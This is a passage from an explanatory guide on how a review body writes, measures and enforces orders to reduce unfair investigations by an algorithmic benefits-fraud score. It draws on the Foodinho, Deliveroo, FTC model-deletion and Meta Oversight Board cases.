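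The Borda rule would also choose option 1, by 37 points to 29 for option 3. But if the agency added two slightly worse near-copies of option 3, and every member ranked them just below the original, option 3 would win by 59 points to 57. No member would have changed how they rank the original options, and 10 of the 15 would still prefer option 1 to option 3.

Lee and colleagues thought manipulation almost impossible in WeBuildAI, because each person's model took part in many decisions that nobody could predict. A review body lacks that protection when it votes once, on a short list, and everyone can see what a ranking will do. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) warns that some natural ways of combining preferences are unstable and encourage strategic behaviour, and that people with conflicting values may need a way to debate them. Voting on options two at a time protects the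 result against copied options in this case. It can fail in others, because a majority may prefer the first option to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. The body's rules should cover that situation, for example by keeping the present system until members have discussed the options again.

### The order

Option 1 passes, and the body issues this order on 1 February 2027.

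| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Finding | Last year the agency investigated 660 of 4,750 blameless claimants with irregular pay (13.9 percent) and 780 of 14,250 other blameless claimants (5.5 percent). |
| Reasons | Both groups make errors equally often, so the difference comes from the score. We consider it unfair. To reduce it, we accept that the agency will probably catch 15 fewer errors, find €9,000 less and wrongly investigate about 165 more people with steady wages. We reject the new objective because it would wrongly investigate more people overall and catch fewer errors. |
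| Exact change | The share of blameless people whom the agency investigates must be no more than 1.25 times as high among claimants with irregular pay as among other claimants. Among other claimants, it must not exceed 7 percent. The agency may choose the method. |
| Owner | The agency's director of benefits, who is also responsible for any work by the vendor. |
| Deadline | 30 June 2027, with a written progress report by 30 April. |
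| Acceptance test | The body's analyst runs the new version on last year's 20,000 claims before launch, then measures both shares again on the first six months of live claims. The analyst estimates the number of blameless people from investigation results and a random check of unflagged claims. Both limits must hold both times. |
| Expiry | 30 June 2029, unless the body renews the order after a review that begins by 31 March 2029. |
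| Appeal | The agency may appeal to the administrative court by 3 March 2027 on the grounds that the body lacked the power to make the order, followed an unfair procedure or ordered something infeasible. The deadline stands unless the court suspends it. |

The 7 percent limit is needed because the agency could satisfy the ratio alone by raising group A's rate to 11.2 percent and leaving group B's at 13.9 percent. It would then wrongly investigate about 1,600 people in group A, twice as many as now, and no fewer in group B. With both limits, the agency can wrongly investigate at most about 1,410 people in total, fewer than it does today. The staff's predictions of 6.6 and 7.6 percent leave a little room for error.

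The order's written reasons include the drawbacks that members accepted, because the next review will need them. If the agency catches 150 fewer errors instead of the predicted 15, members will know that the order rested on a bad prediction, and they can change it without admitting that their values were wrong. In their dissent, the caseworkers could ask the agency to record how many people with irregular pay later receive large repayment demands, so that the body can check in 2029 whether their fear was justified.

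Leaving the method to the agency gives it several ways to comply. It could obtain monthly wage records that separate late payments from real changes in pay, retrain the model, or require a higher score before it investigates someone with irregular pay. Its lawyers should check the last method before the agency uses it. Treating people differently according to how they are paid may be lawful, but it may be unlawful if the difference closely correlates with nationality or sex.

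### Two orders that would fail

Unlike an order that sets a ratio of 1.25, "The agency shall reduce bias in the score" requires almost nothing. The agency could reply that the score already catches 56 percent of errors in both groups, so by that measure there is no bias to reduce. It could also drop the pay field and report that the ratio had fallen from 2.54 to 1.97, although 35 more blameless people would face an investigation each year. Without a measure, deadline or responsible official in the order, the petitioners could not show that the agency had disobeyed.

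The opposite mistake is to specify the model's settings in the order. Suppose the body orders the agency to cut the weight of the pay field by 60 percent and raise the threshold for group B from 80 to 86. This might meet the limit in June. When the vendor retrains the model in September, other fields could have the same effect as the pay field did, and the gap could return while the agency still complied with the order. The body would be responsible for the failure, and it would have ruled out improving the wage records, which might have helped both groups.

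An order does need technical detail when the problem is the use of certain data itself. If members had chosen option 2 because they thought it wrong to treat irregular pay as suspicious, a limit on outcomes would not have been enough. They would have had to name the field, ban any variable the agency calculates from it, and say whether investigators could still look at that field on paper.

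## Checking that the ordered change was made

The agency in the worked example has until 30 June 2027 to bring its score within the two limits. If its director of benefits truthfully reports on that day that the vendor has installed a new version, the review body still won't know whether fewer people with irregular pay face needless investigations. The body's own analyst has to measure that, starting before the old version is gone.

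### From the old version to a closed order

1. Freeze the old version. The agency saves the model, its threshold and its input data, and gives the analyst a copy. When the analyst reruns last year's claims, the copy should flag the same 660 and 780 blameless people as the order's finding. If it doesn't, something is missing, and later comparisons will mean little. Amsterdam had this problem when it could not fully reproduce its earlier results.
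2. Run the old and new versions on the same claims, so that an easier year cannot explain an improvement. The new version should flag 1,400 claims in group A, where the old one flagged 1,200. Nobody has investigated at least 200 of those, so caseworkers should check a random sample from the files before launch.
3. Inspect the change record. The analyst compares what the vendor says it altered with what differs between the two versions. An unexplained difference is a reason to delay the launch.
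4. Release the new version in stages, starting in April with one claim in ten, picked at random. A month at that rate covers about 40 blameless people in group B, of whom the score would wrongly flag three. That is far too few to measure a ratio, but a fault that doubled the total number of flags from 15 to 30 would be obvious.
5. Measure live results by counting the people investigated, whatever the software recommended.
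6. Report to the body. The analyst gives both shares as numbers of people, says how uncertain they are and lists anything the agency failed to supply. The agency can attach a reply.
7. Close the order or reopen it. The limits apply until the order expires, even after the body closes its check. If the agency did the work badly, it gets a short new deadline. If it did everything the order required of it and the gap remains, the staff's prediction was wrong and members have to choose again.

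### How sure the body can be after one year

Suppose the live results match the staff's forecast exactly. In the first year, the agency wrongly investigates 360 of 4,750 blameless people in group B and 945 of 14,250 in group A:

ratio = (360 ÷ 4,750) ÷ (945 ÷ 14,250) = 7.58% ÷ 6.63% = 1.14

This is below the limit of 1.25, but the body also wants to know how the score will treat next year's claimants. A slightly different set of people could easily have produced 340 or 380 wrongful investigations in group B. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95 percent interval, calculated by a method that captures the true value 95 times in 100. For a ratio, they work with its natural logarithm:

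standard error = √(1/360 − 1/4,750 + 1/945 − 1/14,250) = 0.0596

margin = e^(1.96 × 0.0596) = 1.124

interval = 1.143 ÷ 1.124 to 1.143 × 1.124, or about 1.02 to 1.28

The upper end is above 1.25, so one year of results does not confirm that the agency is within the limit. After two years at the same rates, all four counts double, the standard error falls to 0.0422, and the interval narrows to about 1.05 to 1.24. The same is true of the 7 percent limit for group A, where the interval runs from 6.2 to 7.04 percent after one year and from 6.3 to 6.9 percent after two.

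The order requires a test of live results after only six months, when the interval would be 0.97 to 1.35, and the test uses only the measured ratio. A score with a true ratio of 1.14 would fail this test by chance about one time in seven, and one with a true ratio of 1.35 would pass about one time in six.

How long confirmation takes depends on how far below the limit the agency aims:

| Measured ratio | Claims needed to confirm it is below 1.25 | Time at 20,000 claims a year |
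|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 6,100 | Under 4 months |
| 1.10 | 17,200 | 10 months |
| 1.14 | 34,000 | 20 months |
| 1.20 | 158,000 | Nearly 8 years |

An agency that wants the body's scrutiny to end soon therefore has a reason to do better than the limit requires.

### Finding out who is blameless

The figure of 4,750 blameless people in group B depends on the random check of unflagged claims, because investigations identify only the 360 who were flagged by mistake. If the check finds errors in about 3.5 percent of the group's 4,550 unflagged claims, the figure is right. If it finds errors in 14.5 percent, only 4,250 people in the group are blameless, and the ratio rises to 1.28. An agency that skipped the check and assumed the old error rate would still report a ratio of 1.14.

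A small sample is enough, because checking 200 unflagged claims in each group widens the one-year interval only slightly, to between 1.01 and 1.29. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of wrongful investigations. But nearly 400 of the people checked would be blameless, more than the score wrongly flags in group B in a year. Caseworkers should therefore use records the agency already holds, and contact a claimant only if they find a discrepancy. The order should exempt these checks from the limits on investigations.

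The people doing the check should not know which claims the score flagged, since they may look harder at those. A second reader should also review some of the errors investigators report. If investigators began counting a €2 discrepancy as an error, the number of wrongful investigations would fall without any benefit to claimants. A drop in the average overpayment, which was €600 before the order, would be a warning sign of this.

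### What the order should say about sample size and delay

The acceptance test needs a fuller text than the one the body issued in February:

- **Sample.** The analyst reports after 10,000, 20,000 and 35,000 live claims, and checks at least 200 unflagged claims in each group every year.
- **Pass.** Both intervals lie wholly within the limits.
- **Breach.** Either interval lies wholly above its limit. After six months, that would take a measured ratio of about 1.45.
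- **Unresolved.** Anything else. Measurement continues and the interim measures stay in place.

At 20,000 claims a year, the agency reaches 35,000 at the end of March 2029, when the body has to begin its review. Producing three reports raises the risk that at least one will be misleading by chance, so the analyst should use a stricter interval for the first two.

Interim measures protect people while the result is uncertain. A second caseworker could read the payslips before the agency suspends any payment in group B. At 450 flags a year, that is about nine files a week. The agency should also keep the last approved version ready to restore. After a confirmed breach, it should stop investigating people in group B based on the score alone until it has fixed the fault.

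### Foodinho and Deliveroo

Foodinho runs the Glovo delivery app in Italy. When inspectors from the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, visited in July 2019, the company was giving each courier an "excellence" score, and high scorers could book shifts first. Garante Privacy's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021) lists the weights as 35 percent each for productivity and work in busy hours, 15 for customer feedback, 10 for completed deliveries and 5 for feedback from shops and restaurants. A separate system called Jarvis allocated orders, according to Garante Privacy's *Abstract of Italian SA’s order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*.

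In June 2021 the authority used its GDPR powers to fine Foodinho €2.6 million and order changes. Inspectors returned between December 2022 and July 2023, and Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) records what they found.

| | Ordered in 2021 | Found in 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Prevent improper or discriminatory use of feedback, and check again whenever its role in the score changes; start within 60 days and finish within another 90 | Customers' feedback made up 33 percent of the score in Florence; every Italian courier also had a meaningless fixed "rating" of 4.5 |
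| Job allocation | Let couriers contest automated decisions and get a person to intervene, within 60 days; check the algorithms' accuracy regularly, on the same timetable as ratings | Software still allocated shifts and orders, and blocked accounts, without adequate safeguards |
| Data use | Set storage periods and limit staff access, within 60 days | Foodinho had set a limit of ten years, which also covered location data |

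The authority concluded that Foodinho had made no significant change to how it handled couriers' data. A vague order can even make a practice worse. In 2019 the company kept maps of couriers' routes for about ten months. The order required it to define its storage periods but set no maximum, and it chose ten years. Foodinho also gave customers' feedback more weight. If it did so after the order, that should have prompted a new check, but the decision gives no date for the change.

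Foodinho had challenged the 2021 order in court and asked the authority to suspend the new case until that challenge ended, but the authority went ahead. It had opened the case only because newspapers reported that Foodinho had deactivated the account of Sebastian Galassi, a courier who died after a road accident while making a delivery in October 2022. The authority carried out its first new inspection 18 months after the order.

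The 2021 order required a documented report within 90 days, but the company had 150 days to finish checking its algorithms, so the report was due two months before the most important results. A review body should set the final report's deadline after the last test.

Several of the company's assurances proved unreliable when inspectors examined its systems. It said that it did not use "bad rating" or "many reassignments" (handing back too many orders) as reasons to block couriers in Italy, but its own data showed that staff had used them. It also submitted an expert report to show that people, not software, deactivated accounts. The experts had selected only deactivations linked to a staff member's email address, which excluded any that the software had made by itself. Foodinho did not know about the fixed rating until the inspectors found it, and removed it in January 2024. An analyst who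 writes the database queries, instead of accepting the operator's extracts, is much more likely to find such problems.

A court in Palermo ruled in November 2023 that three of the score's four criteria were discriminatory. These three rewarded couriers for completing more deliveries, working at busy times and turning up for booked shifts. The court ordered Foodinho to draw up a plan to remove the discriminatory effects.

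The 2024 order was more specific. Garante Privacy fined Foodinho €5 million, banned it from using facial recognition on couriers and gave it 30 days to delete their biometric data. Most other changes were due within 60 days. Foodinho had to train the staff who review automated decisions and let them disregard the algorithm's output. It also had to turn off location tracking when the app was in the background. The algorithm checks had to start within 60 days and finish within another 90.

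The company said it would not contest these measures but asked for more time because they were technically complex. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches*, the authority granted 90 extra days, which moved the deadline to 120 days for deleting biometric data and 150 days for most other changes. The company had a further 90 days to complete the algorithm checks, or about eight months in total. Extra time for a difficult change is reasonable, but couriers kept working under the old arrangements in the meantime, so an extension should come with interim protection.

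The authority fined Deliveroo €2.5 million in July 2021 over similar practices. A&O Shearman's *Italian data protection authority fines 2 food delivery companies* says that Deliveroo had not been open enough about the algorithms that assigned orders and booked shifts. The company had to explain the algorithms properly and regularly check that their results were correct. Garante Privacy's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Deliveroo Italy s.r.l* (2021) also required a documented report within 90 days. The Foodinho case shows that such a report is weak evidence of compliance until somebody inspects the system.

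### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has ordered companies to destroy models built with data they should not have used. One of the first such orders, in 2019, covered algorithms that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had derived from Facebook users' data. In 2021 the FTC ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models developed with users' photos. In 2022 it made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, delete models built on data that a diet app had collected from children without their parents' consent.

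The Federal Trade Commission's 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid concerned harm from the facial recognition system itself, which had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. The order banned the company from using such technology for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any models built from them. Rite Aid also had to tell outside firms that held the images or models to delete them.

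Deleting a model prevents a company from keeping the benefit of data it obtained unlawfully, which a fine alone might not do. Deletion is also easy to order, since nobody has to agree on a ratio. But a deletion order doesn't specify what a replacement should aim at, and the replacement may already exist. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, said it had released a new model that used none of the app's photos several months before the FTC announced the settlement.

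Deletion is also hard to verify, because an inspector can confirm that a file is gone from one server but can't rule out copies elsewhere. The Everalbum order dealt with this by requiring written statements, sworn under penalty of perjury, that the company had made the deletions. A review body could demand the same, along with a list of every copy the vendor and its contractors held. It could also run test claims through the live system, since results identical to the deleted model's would suggest that a copy is still in use.

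### How the Oversight Board follows up

Meta has to carry out the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts within seven days, unless that would break the law. Outsiders can often check this by seeing whether a post is back online. Policy recommendations are harder to check. Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days, and board staff then track what it does. The staff distinguish between recommendations that published information shows Meta has implemented and those that Meta only says it has implemented.

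The board sometimes obtains figures on the effects of its recommendations. In one of its first cases, Instagram's software had removed a Brazilian woman's post about breast cancer symptoms because it detected nudity. The board recommended better detection of text on images, so that the software could recognise health campaigns. Meta reported that over 30 days in early 2023, the improved system sent human reviewers about 2,500 posts that it would previously have removed. This is good evidence that a recommendation changed an automated system, but Meta produced the number and the board could not rerun the test. The housing body's analyst can rerun such tests, so the body should mark each part of an order as either measured by its own staff or reported by the agency.

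### How compliance goes wrong

After the body bans a field, the model may use other fields as a substitute. Under option 2, which removed the measure of irregular pay, staff expected the ratio to fall only from 2.54 to 1.97, so other fields already accounted for well over half of the gap. If the analyst can still predict from the remaining fields who has irregular pay, and the new scores rank people much as the old ones did, the model is probably using a substitute. The body can extend the ban to that field or add a limit on outcomes, which would apply whatever substitute the model used.

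Retraining can unintentionally undo an ordered change. When it does, the ratio typically jumps on the day the new version goes live, whereas a gradual rise suggests that the claimants are changing. Every retrained version should go through the comparison on past claims before launch, and the agency should restore the last approved version if the live ratio jumps. The Italian authority required a new check only when Foodinho changed its use of feedback, but changes to other factors can bring back the same problem.

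Caseworkers may also disregard the new output. Suppose they think the score now misses too many errors in group B, and they investigate 100 more blameless people there. The ratio for the software's flags would still be 1.14, but the ratio for people investigated would be 1.46. Comparing the logs of flags with the list of investigations would reveal the difference. The agency should not ban overrides, because the caseworkers may be right, and they had warned about missed errors before the vote. It should count these investigations towards the limit and send the caseworkers' reasons to the body, which can reconsider the order if the caseworkers are finding real errors.

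An operator can also claim that the order no longer applies. Foodinho argued that it did not need to assess the risks of its scoring system because it made no fully automated decisions. The housing agency might rename its score a "workload tool", or retire it and buy a similar one. If investigators still open files on the same kinds of people, the practice has not changed. The order should cover any method the agency uses to select claims, including a successor system or a caseworker's spreadsheet. Withdrawing a faulty system can still be right, as long as the body measures whatever replaces it against the same limits.

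### Penalties that make orders hold

Foodinho's second fine was nearly twice its first, partly because the authority treated the earlier violations as an aggravating factor. But Italian law let the company settle by paying half, and it did, paying €2.5 million, or about €68 for each of the 36,545 couriers active in 2022. The legal maximum was at least €20 million. A fine that small may cost a company less than changing how it allocates work.

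Violating an existing FTC order can be much more expensive, with civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. But the penalty can come years after the order. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated a 2012 order on privacy.

A city agency would pay a fine out of public money, so the housing order needs consequences that affect the system and the people in charge of it. The director of benefits should personally sign the compliance report and face a penalty for knowingly false statements. If the report is more than 30 days late, the agency should be barred from using the score on group B until the report arrives. The law should make that suspension automatic, because otherwise the review body would have to go to court each time and the agency could gain months by doing nothing. The agency could ask a judge to lift the suspension, but it would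 have to bring the missing figures.
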